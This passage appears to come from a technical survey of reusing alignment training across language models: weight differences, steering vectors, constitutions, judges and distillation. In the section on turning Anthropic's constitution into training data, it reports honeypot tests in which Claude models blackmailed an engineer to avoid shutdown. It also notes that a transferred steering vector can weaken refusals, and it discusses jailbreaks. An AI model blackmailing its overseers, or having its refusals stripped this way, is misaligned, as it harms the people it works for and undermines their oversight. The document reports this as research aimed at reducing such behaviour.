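In an appendix, Lin and colleagues copied the separate stages of alignment training from Tulu 3 8B, which was trained from the Llama 3.1 base model by imitation, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. With the weight difference from each stage added, the Llama 3.0 base model scored 69.1, 82.9 and 82.4 on instruction following, compared with 72.0, 81.7 and 81.5 for the Tulu models themselves. Copying thus preserved the effects of preference training as well as those of imitation.

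The receiving model can be one that has already been fine-tuned. Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3.0 Instruct on about 15,000 examples each in Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish, and added each resulting change in weights to Llama 3.1 Instruct. Llama 3.1 Instruct's score on a multilingual knowledge test rose from 27.7 to 43.2 for Turkish and from 27.6 to 32.3 for Malagasy. It fell slightly for Sinhala, in which Llama 3.1 Instruct was already better than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct.

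None of the tests in the main results or appendices measures safety or refusals. A high score for following instructions does not show that the copied model would refuse harmful instructions.

### Larger models and newly learned facts

In *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the same addition at Meta and checked the hypothesis behind it by measuring whether the weight differences of various tuned models point in the same direction. The differences for Llama 3 Instruct and Llama 3.1 Instruct were notably similar. But a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a difference almost unrelated to that of Llama 3.1 Instruct, although both started from the same base model. Cao and colleagues attribute the similarity between the two Instruct models to shared training data.

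At 70 billion parameters, adding the weight difference between Llama 3 Instruct and its base model to the Llama 3.1 base model gave about 95% of Llama 3.1 Instruct's average score on twelve tests. Averaging the published scores gives 75.9 for the resulting model, 80.1 for Llama 3.1 Instruct and 76.2 for the older Llama 3 Instruct, so a developer who kept Llama 3 Instruct would have done just as well. At 8 billion parameters, the model made this way scored about one point higher than Llama 3 Instruct and reached 90% of Llama 3.1 Instruct's average.

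Copying is more useful when the new base model has learned something the old one did not know. Cao and colleagues continued pretraining the Llama 3.1 base models on a document about an unfamiliar subject, then added the difference in weights between the original base models and Llama 3.1 Instruct. The resulting models correctly answered 76.7% of 60 questions about the document, while the ordinary Instruct models answered none correctly. The 8B version kept most of its other skills. Its instruction-following score rose from 71.5 to 73.9, but it lost about nine points on a programming test and eleven on a test of using software tools.

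The added difference does not need fine scaling. When Cao and colleagues multiplied it by factors from 0.5 to 1.5, performance changed slowly and usually peaked near 1. They also propose a formula that predicts the score on any test as the new base model's score plus the old base model's gain from fine-tuning. Across more than 500 measurements for each model size, the formula explained over 99% of the variation, but single predictions can still be well off. For instruction following at 8B, it gives 32.3 + (66.2 − 40.0) = 58.5, while the model with the added difference scored 72.3. Like Lin and colleagues, Cao and colleagues did not include a safety test among their main benchmarks.

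### When the two models are too far apart

The Llama experiments don't show how much two base models can differ before copying fails. To test this, Lin and colleagues used five published checkpoints (copies saved during pretraining) of OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The first three come from the main stage of pretraining, after about 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps. The last two come from a short second stage on higher-quality data, after 6,000 and 12,000 further steps. The researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and added the resulting weight difference to each of the other four checkpoints. The table gives the accuracy on grade-school mathematics.

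| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| + difference from 1 | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| + difference from 2 | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| + difference from 3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| + difference from 4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| + difference from 5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
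| Its own fine-tuning | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

The fourth checkpoint's difference raised the fifth's score from 65.5 to 77.1, slightly above what the fifth's own fine-tuning achieved, while the first checkpoint's difference lowered it to 19.6. Both differences came from the same data and training procedure, so the distance between the models probably caused the opposite results.

Lin and colleagues conclude that copying works best between models that are linearly connected. Two models are linearly connected if mixing their weights in any proportion gives a model that works about as well as the originals. A change to the weights that reduces one model's error then probably reduces the other's too. If the models are not linearly connected, the same change can increase the other's error. Lin and colleagues do not report the errors of the mixtures, but infer which models are connected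 from which transfers succeeded.

They also conclude that stronger models make better use of a copied difference. The effect of strength is harder to separate from the effect of distance, because the two strongest checkpoints are only 6,000 steps apart, while the first three are about 300,000 steps apart. Distance may not be the full explanation, though, since the third and fourth checkpoints are also 6,000 steps apart and the fourth's difference did not help the third. The receiving model may need some of the underlying skill before a copied difference can bring it out. In the appendix, differences from the finished OLMo 2 models did not help a very early checkpoint, and its knowledge score fell from 25.0 to about 1.

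A copy that performs badly can still be a useful starting point for further fine-tuning. With the first checkpoint's difference added, the fifth checkpoint scored 19.6 before further fine-tuning and 78.6 after it, compared with 75.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. This comparison favors copying, because the difference already came from one full training run on the same examples.

### Matching up less similar models

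Two networks can compute the same thing with their units in a different order. Suppose a small network has one unit that responds to insults and another that responds to greetings, and a second network has the same units in the opposite order. A weight difference that makes the first network react more strongly to insults would make the second react more strongly to greetings. Reordering units along with their connections does not change what a network computes, so researchers can match the second network's order to the first's before adding the difference. They call this reordering re-basin because it moves one model into the other's basin, a region of low loss.

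*Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) adapted re-basin to transformers, the networks behind current language models. Transformers group many of their units into parallel attention heads, and mixing units from different heads would change what the network computes. The paper's method, TransFusion, therefore pairs whole heads first, using a measure that does not depend on the order of the units inside them, and then matches the units within each pair. It needs the two models' weights but no data.

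Matching the order of units recovered only a small part of the possible improvement. On four image-classification tasks, plain addition lowered the new model's accuracy by 0.2 to 22.0 points, while TransFusion raised it by 0.2 to 5.0 points. On three of these tasks, the new model started at 43% to 49% accuracy, whereas directly fine-tuning the original model had reached well over 95%.

Later methods use a few examples of the task. GradFix, from Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, deletes the parts of the difference that point uphill for the new model. For a small change, the error changes by approximately

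g₁Δ₁ + g₂Δ₂ + …

where Δ₁ is the change to the first weight and g₁ is the slope of the error as that weight increases. Take the difference from the two-weight example, +0.08 and −0.05, and suppose the slopes at the new model are −1 and −3. The sum is −0.08 + 0.15 = +0.07, so adding the whole difference makes the model worse. GradFix drops the second change, whose sign is wrong, and the error falls by 0.08.

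Neither method can handle models of different widths, whose weight matrices have different shapes. Theseus, introduced by Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, runs the same inputs through both models and finds the rotation that best lines up their activations. It computes one rotation for what enters a layer and another for what leaves it, then uses the two to convert the weight difference:

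new difference = (output rotation)ᵀ × old difference × (input rotation)

The superscript T means that the matrix's rows and columns change places.

*Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) keeps this formula but finds the output rotation differently. Each step of gradient descent changes a layer's weights by the product of its input activations and the slope of the error with respect to its output. A weight difference is the sum of many such products, so the paper's method, BiCo, lines up activations on the input side and slopes on the output side. It still doesn't require training the new model.

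Son and colleagues compared these methods on eight image tasks, using two models with the same architecture but different pretraining data. The three methods listed just before direct fine-tuning in the table used five examples per class.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| New model without a difference | 62.2% |
| Plain addition | 54.2% |
| TransFusion | 63.7% |
| Theseus | 68.9% |
| GradFix | 70.8% |
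| BiCo | 80.0% |
| Direct fine-tuning of the new model | 92.9% |

BiCo achieved 58% of the gain from direct fine-tuning, and Theseus achieved 22%. Rinaldi and colleagues got 73.7% from Theseus in their own tests of a similar transfer, but they chose the best scale for each difference, while Son and colleagues did not adjust the scale. BiCo also transferred differences to a larger image model with twice as many layers, where it raised accuracy from 70.3% to 83.2%, compared with 94.7% for direct fine-tuning.

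The evidence for language is more limited. Both groups copied differences from the 3-billion-parameter version of T5, an older text model, to a smaller one, and tested how well a simple classifier could use the result. With 50 examples, BiCo raised average accuracy from 54.7% to 67.0%, compared with 86.8% for full fine-tuning. Rinaldi and colleagues also improved a T5 model's summaries. None of the tests of TransFusion, Theseus and BiCo involved chat models or measured helpfulness or harmlessness. *SafeGene (2026)* packages safety training as a reusable set of weight changes, but only within a single model family.

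### Carrying a steering vector to a larger model

A steering vector is much smaller than a weight difference, with one number for each activation in a layer, or a few thousand in all. Researchers usually find one by running two sets of texts through a model, one that shows a behaviour and one that does not, and subtracting the average activations of the second set from those of the first. The vector works like the direction that made Aligner edit more or less, and a multiplier sets its strength.

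Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, asked whether a vector from a small model can steer a larger one. Their hypothesis applies to models with the same tokenizer and similar training data. It supposes that such models learn the same underlying features, such as "this text is in French", and that each model stores them as a different linear mixture. A linear map should then convert one model's activations into the other's:

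large model's activations ≈ A × small model's activations + p

Here A is a matrix and p is a fixed offset. Suppose the small model has two activations and the large model has three. The trained map predicts that the large model's first activation equals the small model's first, its second is twice the small model's second, and its third is the sum of the small model's two. The map then turns the steering vector (0.5, −1) into (0.5, −2, −0.5).

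Bello and colleagues fitted the map between Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They ran 10 million tokens of ordinary text through both models, recorded the activations at layer 20 of each, and adjusted A and p to reduce the prediction error. Fitting the map requires no labels or examples of the behaviour, so the same map can transfer any number of vectors.

The researchers first tried three simple behaviours: writing in capital letters, mentioning dogs and continuing in French. With the small model's dog vector, the large model continued a sentence unrelated to dogs by bringing in a dog-catcher and a puppy. Vectors worked better when the researchers mapped the small model's individual features to the large model without going through the small model's activations. This fits the hypothesis, because a small model's activations may not preserve every feature perfectly.

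A larger test covered 13 traits, including openness, narcissism and support for deontology (the view that duties matter more than outcomes). Each question offered two answers, one of which expressed the trait. The researchers measured how strongly the large model favoured that answer, once with its own steering vector and once with one from the small model. Across questions and steering strengths, the average correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.98, depending on the trait.

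These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the same large model answered the same questions both times. Its scores would agree to some extent even if neither vector had any effect. A better measure is how much of the intended change the carried vector produces. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching (2025)* reports such a measure for the same pair of Gemma models, using vectors that make a model answer in another language. The carried vectors worked nearly as well as the large model's own for some languages and barely worked for others.

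Bello and colleagues also found that a vector transferred between the Gemma models could weaken refusals of harmful requests, so the technique can spread unsafe behaviour too.

*VERS (2026)* later tested transfer across a wider range of model sizes. It describes a steering vector from Qwen3-1.7B that shortens a model's reasoning and reduces the number of paragraphs expressing self-doubt. The researchers used linear maps to transfer the vector to larger Qwen3 models, and it had both effects at every size tested, up to 235 billion parameters. They had to tune its strength separately for each model.

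### Steering across model families

All of these transfers stay within one model family. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested three models from different families, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. They fitted the maps on activations at the end of 12,800 neutral texts, so the models did not have to split those texts into the same tokens. Different tokenizers, which hinder guided decoding, were therefore not an obstacle.

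They transferred vectors for truthfulness and for positive sentiment between every pair of models, in both directions. For truthfulness, they measured how much a vector increased the model's preference for a true answer over the most likely false one. A strong enough vector changes a model's behaviour in many ways, so they scaled every vector to cause the same amount of change on unrelated text. The transferred vectors had between 44% and 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors.

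Sadeghi and Becker also carried probes, which are directions that detect a concept in a model's activations without changing them. The probes kept 81% to 91% of their accuracy above chance. A developer who tests a map only on recognising concepts may therefore overestimate how well it works for steering. Some of the loss may come from the maps, which predicted activations less well on the truthfulness and sentiment texts than on neutral ones.

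Their last experiment is closer to an alignment criterion, since an honest model should admit when it does not know something. They steered each model towards saying so on questions about little-known facts. With its own vector, each model withheld 18 to 44 percentage points more of the wrong answers it had been unsure of, but only 2 to 5 points more of the wrong answers it had given consistently. Vectors from the other models achieved 30% to 79% of the gain on unsure answers.

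Given these results, a developer with five unrelated models could reuse steering vectors more easily than weight differences. One model could supply the vector, and each of the other four would need a suitable steering strength and a map fitted on unlabelled text. The developer would still have to test the vector on every model, because transferred vectors kept less than half of their effect in some pairs of models.

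## The view that criteria, data and judges should be reused and each model retrained

A weight difference or a steering vector works only if the receiving model resembles the model it came from. Written rules and pairs of answers with the better one labeled don't have this limit. Some developers therefore keep the inputs to alignment training and repeat the training for every model. On this view, people need to do the laborious work of deciding what a good answer is only once, and machines can then turn those decisions into training data and rewards for each new model.

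Large developers already work partly in this way. Anthropic began training its Claude models with a written constitution in 2023. In January 2026, it replaced the original list of principles with *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a longer document that also gives reasons for the behaviour the company wants. Claude models use the constitution to write documents, conversations and answers, and to rank possible answers, all of which Anthropic can use to train later versions of Claude. Anthropic also released the text under a licence that lets anyone use it without asking permission.

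OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company has placed in the public domain. While revising it, OpenAI ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. The same document can be used to test every new model. OpenAI collected difficult prompts for each principle, written by models and reviewed by human experts, and used them to compare newer systems with older ones. Guo and Wolfe (2026) later published a larger set of such tests in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. Some parts of the document concern the company rather than the model, such as OpenAI's commitment never to use system messages (hidden instructions to the model) to make ChatGPT less objective.

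### From a document to training data

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how Anthropic turned its constitution into training examples. They measured the results with honeypots, which are fictional situations that tempt a model to pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, acted unethically 22% of the time on average across three such tests.

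Their most efficient dataset consists of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. The process has six steps:

1. Split the constitution into sections small enough to handle separately.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message for each scenario.
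4. Have Claude review the message and improve it.
5. Generate an answer, with an added instruction that encourages Claude to follow the constitution.
6. Show Claude the whole conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

After training on these conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 1% of cases. Leaving out step 4 raised the rate to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6, in which Claude compares its answer with the written text, raised it to 19%, so nearly all of the benefit depended on that step.

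The researchers also tried the more direct approach of training the model on about 10,000 honeypots similar to the tests, keeping only examples in which the model had behaved well. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also contained good ethical reasoning, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much data. The advice conversations achieved the same with a twenty-eighth of that text, although they did not resemble the tests, since the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The model trained on them also did best on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. Data that teaches general reasons is more reusable than data made to fix one failure, because it should still help when the next model fails in a different way.

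Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. With enough of this data, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a test on a smaller Claude model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a similar process for the company's o-series models, which write out their reasoning before answering. OpenAI first trains a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gives the model prompts on safety topics with the relevant part of OpenAI's safety specification, and the model reasons about the rules and answers. A reward model, also given the specification, filters the results. OpenAI then removes the specification from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules without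 seeing them. Finally, during reinforcement learning, the same reward model scores new answers against the specification.

In one example, a user encodes a request for a payment method that the police cannot trace and asks the model not to print the decoded message. o1 decodes the request in its reasoning, recalls the rule against helping with crimes and refuses. OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

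The table shows how the two companies divide this work between people and machines.

| Work | Who does it | What a new model requires |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the document | People, with contributions from Claude models at Anthropic | The same text or a revision |
| Writing answers that follow it | A language model | Reuse or automatic repetition |
| Checking answers against it | A language model or reward model that reads it | Automatic repetition |
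| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Machines | A full repetition |
| Finding out why a model misbehaves | Researchers | New work whenever a new kind of failure appears |

The last row is the main exception to the claim that people have to do their part only once. Nearly all of the safety data for the Claude 4 models was ordinary chats. Kutasov and colleagues explain that this had been enough for earlier models, which people used mostly for chat, but not for models that use software tools on their own. They found data that worked only after much trial and error, which they consider one of the most important parts of their project.

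Even so, they could reuse some existing training tasks. They left the users' requests unchanged and added varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model did not need. Mixing the modified tasks with the originals made the model improve somewhat faster on the honeypots.

Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. This is good evidence that one company can repeat the process, but weaker evidence that other developers can. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on two classes of Claude models and warn that other base models may respond differently. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) applies OpenAI's method to weaker models, using training answers written by stronger reasoning models. The study traces unsafe behaviour in the resulting models back to their base models, so training on good answers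 does not fully erase what a model learned before.

### Judges that read the criterion

An ordinary reward model needs new labels and training for every new criterion, while a judge that takes the criterion as part of its prompt needs only a new prompt. Given the same two answers, the judge could rate the shorter one higher for a customer service chatbot and the more detailed one higher for a research assistant.

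In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained such a judge and tested it on criteria that were not in its training data. They wrote 200 principles about the content, structure, tone, logic and style of answers, and used 150 for training and 50 for the test. For every combination of principle and prompt, several language models wrote answers, and four others (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) ranked them. An algorithm then kept the longest ranking on which enough of the four agreed.

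The judge, RewardAnything-8B, is the general-purpose model Qwen3-8B trained by reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning and then score and rank the answers. The reward depended on how well its ranking matched the agreed one, with larger penalties for larger mistakes. If the correct scores are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two answers lowers the reward more than swapping the last two. The table shows how often each judge ordered a pair of answers correctly under the 50 new principles, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

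| Judge | Kind of model | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | General-purpose | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything-8B | Trained to follow principles | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General-purpose | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General-purpose | 72.8% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | Ordinary reward model | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | General-purpose | 71.3% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | Ordinary reward model | 64.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary reward model | 63.0% |

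Training raised Qwen3-8B's score by more than ten points on criteria that were not in its training data. A version trained without the principles reached only 67.4%, and one trained by imitation reached 62.3%, below Qwen3-8B's score before this training. But the new principles came from the same authors and the same five categories as the old ones, and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 had helped to decide the correct order. A large general-purpose model could also follow new criteria about as well without special training. Similarly, general-purpose models could correct answers about as well as some trained correctors.

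Yu and colleagues then used the judge to align a model with one new and more complex principle. The model had to refuse harmful requests gently and suggest alternatives, without refusing harmless ones. They supplied the text of the principle and 2,000 prompts but no preference data. Compared with the original model, the aligned one wrongly refused slightly fewer harmless requests. It still refused most harmful ones, and more of its refusals offered constructive alternatives. It also did better than a model trained with a Skywork reward model. However, the aligned model and the judge were both made from Qwen3-8B, so the experiment does not test a judge from another lineage.

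In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) let the judge write the criteria itself. Their model, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, reads a question and its answers, writes criteria suited to them, criticises each answer and scores it from 1 to 10. Because the criteria vary between attempts, the judge can repeat the process 32 times and add up the scores. A second model can discard the half of the attempts that look least reliable.

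Principles help a judge only if they are good. In a preliminary experiment on difficult chat questions, the judge Gemma-2-27B-it picked the better answer 59.1% of the time without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with principles that had already led to the correct verdict. Selecting principles that way requires knowing the correct verdict, so 68.0% is closer to a ceiling than to a realistic result. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own principles.

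DeepSeek-GRM-27B averaged 69.9% on four benchmarks with a single attempt, and 72.8% with 32 attempts and the second model. GPT-4o averaged 71.3%. When DeepSeek-GRM-27B did not write principles, its average was 67.5%. An ordinary reward model built from the same base did better on questions with checkable answers, scoring 66.7% against 59.8% for DeepSeek-GRM-27B with a single attempt. These benchmarks measure general judgement, not whether the model can follow a criterion that a developer supplies.

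Safety classifiers, which sort text into allowed and forbidden, can also work from written criteria. The model card for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* describes an open model that reads a policy supplied by the user and decides whether a text violates it. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the model was right 46.3% of the time on an internal test with several policies, compared with 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5. The test is private, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing the two models. TechInformed reports OpenAI's warning that classifiers trained on many labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks. A developer who needs a rule quickly can therefore write a policy instead of labelling new examples, but labels may still be worth collecting for a risk that is hard to describe.

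### Data from models that the new one has overtaken

Preference data contains answers from the models of its time. Training a newer model to imitate those answers makes it worse if it already writes better ones. Preference training can still work, because it uses the difference between two answers.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested this on UltraFeedback. They removed every answer written by models about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better, then trained the stronger Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the rest. Training it to imitate the preferred answers lowered its average on eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1. Training it instead with DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected answers raised the average slightly, from 63.9 to 64.5.

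A simpler experiment shows the mechanism. A model that normally wrote 5.9 bold headings per answer wrote 4.4 after it was trained to imitate answers with three. When it was trained to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, it wrote 81, turning almost every word into a heading. The model had learned the direction of the difference, toward more headings, and went far beyond the number in either example.

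Pan and colleagues' formula for DPO gives one explanation. It multiplies the model's own probability for an answer by the ratio of that answer's probability among preferred answers to its probability among rejected answers. Suppose a strong model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, the model supplying the preferred answers 60% of the time, and the model supplying the rejected answers 40% of the time. With β = 1, the correct answer gets 0.7 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.05 and the wrong one gets 0.3 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.2. After rescaling, the strong model is correct 84% of the time, although both of the other models are less accurate than it was before training.

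Geng and colleagues prove a related result for a simple classifier. They show that a student improves if the useful difference between its two teachers outweighs any of their mistakes that reinforce the student's own. Such reinforcement is rare when the data has many features. If the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%, at least nine in ten pairs of teachers would help once there are more than 2,000 features.

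Geng and colleagues' main experiment compared weak data with the Tulu 3 data, which came from much stronger models. In the Tulu recipe, models with up to 72 billion parameters write answers and GPT-4o scores them, and the scoring alone costs about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the same prompts but took every preferred answer from one small model and every rejected answer from a smaller one in the same family. They assumed the larger model's answer was better, so they needed no labels. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT on each dataset with DPO. The safety scores come from three tests of whether a model refuses unsafe requests and three of whether it resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training.

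| Preference data | General skills (11 tests) | Refusing unsafe requests | Resisting jailbreaks | All six safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.1 | 93.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 | 92.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 96.5 | 82.0 | 89.3 |
| Tulu 3 data from strong models | 63.0 | 95.6 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 96.3 | 74.7 | 85.5 |

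The best weak data matched the strong data on general skills. The same recipe raised OLMo 2 7B's average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's original preference data. Improving the preferred answers made little difference once they were about as good as the receiving model's own. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the preferred answers matters most. But in the case where that quality limits performance, the rejected answers come from the starting model, while here they come from a weaker one.

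The answers also have to differ enough in quality. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved as the gap grew, up to about half a point on a five-point scale. Pairing the 72B model with the 14B or 32B model made the receiving model worse.

Geng and colleagues describe the safety losses as slight. This is fair for the smallest loss, 0.6 points, but less so for the largest, 7.7 points. The models still refused openly unsafe requests, and almost all of the loss came from jailbreaks. Geng and colleagues suggest that the Qwen 3B data did worst because the 3B model is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model. Its answers were better in general, but its answers to jailbreaks were bad examples to train on.

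This cannot explain all of the losses, because the Llama 3B model resists jailbreaks better than the 1B model, and training on its data still led to a loss of eight points. The researchers also suspect that the shared prompts contained too few cases that teach safety. In all four datasets, a larger gain in general skills came with a larger loss in resistance to jailbreaks, which fits a shared cause. A developer who reuses preference data should therefore check the difference between the answers separately for each criterion.

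### Several teachers for one model

Developers can also keep trained models as teachers for a new one. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, they first train a specialist for each area. A student model then writes its own answers, and the specialist for that kind of question supplies its probabilities for every next word. The student learns to bring its own probabilities closer to the specialist's. For one position in the text, the loss is the KL divergence between the two:

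sum over all words t of S(t | s) × log(S(t | s) / T(t | s))

where s is the text so far, S is the student and T is the teacher. If there are two possible words and the student gives them 60% and 40% while the teacher gives them 90% and 10%, the loss is 0.31.

The student's own answers matter because they contain its mistakes. A teacher's worked solution would not show the student how to recover from an error that the teacher never makes. This method avoids that problem, the main weakness of borrowed answers, because the teacher responds to whatever the student has written. However, the student and teacher must split text into the same tokens, as with guided decoding.

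The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialist models, each with 250 billion parameters. Four cover alignment: following instructions, matching human preferences, safety, and abstaining from answering. The other eight cover reasoning and tool use. Only one specialist scores each of the student model's answers, so adding specialists does not increase the computing needed for scoring. The twelve do not all fit on the processors at once, so the system keeps copies in ordinary memory and loads one at a time.

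Other developers divide the work differently. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes just two specialists, one for reasoning and acting with tools and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven, which give the student the probability of each word it chose but not of the other possible words. In both designs, all the student's guidance at this stage comes from the specialists, so the stage needs no new human labels.

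The evidence is mixed on whether this is the best way to combine specialists. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) argues that averaging the specialists' weights, or training on their answers, often improves one area but worsens another. But *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a comparison in which well-tuned training on fixed answers did as well as the on-policy method, and merging weights gave most of the gains. The student can also forget skills that no specialist covers. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), the developers of Nemotron 3 Ultra counter this by using an earlier copy of the student as an extra teacher for those skills.

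### Whether judges pass on their errors

If one judge or teacher shapes many models, its mistakes can reach all of them. Song describes studies in which judge models preferred longer answers, answers from models in their own family, and whichever answer came first. A teacher can also pass on traits that are not visible in its answers. Liu and colleagues warn that principles written by a model can amplify biases in its training data, and recommend keeping people involved.

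Some of these errors reach the trained model. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best weak dataset. A model trained on the new labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained on the original labels, probably because GPT-4o prefers longer answers. At Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues tried to select good behaviour in honeypots with the preference model they used for RLHF. This worked even worse than using a language model with instructions for the task. They believe the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging how to behave in such situations.

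Random mistakes matter much less than consistent ones. GPT-4o disagreed with about a fifth of the labels based on model size, yet models trained on either set of labels had nearly the same average score on general skills (62.9 and 63.4). A flawed model can write training data that leads to better behaviour than its own if it works from a good text. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice conversations that nearly ended its misbehaviour in the honeypots.

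A clearly stated criterion can also reduce a judge's bias toward long, well-formatted answers. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, a judge has to choose a short, correct answer over a long, well-formatted wrong one. Yu and colleagues told every judge to put accuracy before length and style. The Skywork reward model was right on 89.3% of the easy questions but only 52.6% of the hard ones, while RewardAnything fell only from 89.4% to 84.4%. Qwen3-8B, without RewardAnything's special training, scored 76.4% on the easy questions and 74.4% on the hard ones, so most of this resistance to length was there before that training.

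Song also lists remedies that need no new human labels, such as using judges from other model families, correcting for length, changing the order of the answers and pooling several judges. Pooling does not correct an error that all the judges share. To catch such errors, Yu and colleagues had two people check each ranking in their test and kept only those that both accepted. They did not check the training data this way, and a shared error there would pass into the new judge and then into every model it helps to train.

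## Can criteria be combined or added without new training?

Papers use "generalisation" for success at any of three tasks, but success at one does not imply success at the others. The first is applying new preference weights, as when a user wants harmlessness to count for 80% instead of 50% in a model tuned to be helpful and harmless. The model must then produce behaviour that lies between behaviours it has practised. The second is merging two models, such as one tuned for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, which works only if the changes from one training run don't undo those from the other. The third is meeting a new criterion, such as brevity, that no training example rewarded. Here the model can rely only on a description of the criterion.

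### Changing the weights on known criteria

The model in the hunting example receives the preference weights in its prompt, much as PARM's guide receives them through an adapter. The model comes from MAESTRO, Lee and colleagues' method, in which each prompt starts with a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and a short description of each criterion. During training, the program draws weights at random, the model answers, and PPO uses the weighted sum of the answer's scores as the reward.

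The choice of which weights to draw makes a large difference. The program uses a Dirichlet distribution, which produces weights that add up to one and has a parameter α for each criterion. With both parameters at 1, all weightings are equally likely. With both at 5, most draws fall near equal weights, and with both at 0.5, most fall near the extremes. Of these three settings, 5 worked best for harmlessness with helpfulness and worst for humour with helpfulness, so no fixed choice suited both pairs. MAESTRO therefore adjusts the distribution during training. Before each update of the model, it scores a few sampled answers and changes each parameter:

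new αᵢ = αᵢ × exp(−η gᵢ)

Here gᵢ estimates how much the average weighted score would rise if αᵢ rose, and η sets the step size. With η = 0.1 and gᵢ = 1, αᵢ shrinks by about 10%, so the program more often draws weightings on which the model scores badly. A low score can also mean that a trade-off is hard for any model, in which case extra training on it achieves little.

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ties the model's behaviour to the preference weights more directly. Its method, MOC, treats the weights as target rewards. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, average rewards of 0.6 each give a mean squared error of (0.2² + 0.4²) / 2 = 0.10. If the error exceeds a threshold, one part of the objective pushes the first reward up and the second down, while an ordinary RLHF term pushes up the weighted sum. MOC rebalances the two parts at each step to try to improve both.

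The table lists the hypervolumes from the two studies. Rewarded soups averages the weights of separately tuned models, and Bone Soups is a variant of rewarded soups. Panacea feeds the preference weights into small matrices added to the model. The studies used different prompts, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Method | MAESTRO tests, harmless and helpful | MAESTRO tests, humorous and helpful | MOC tests, harmless and helpful | MOC tests, humorous and helpful |
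|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF on a weighted sum | – | – | 9.05 | 6.77 |
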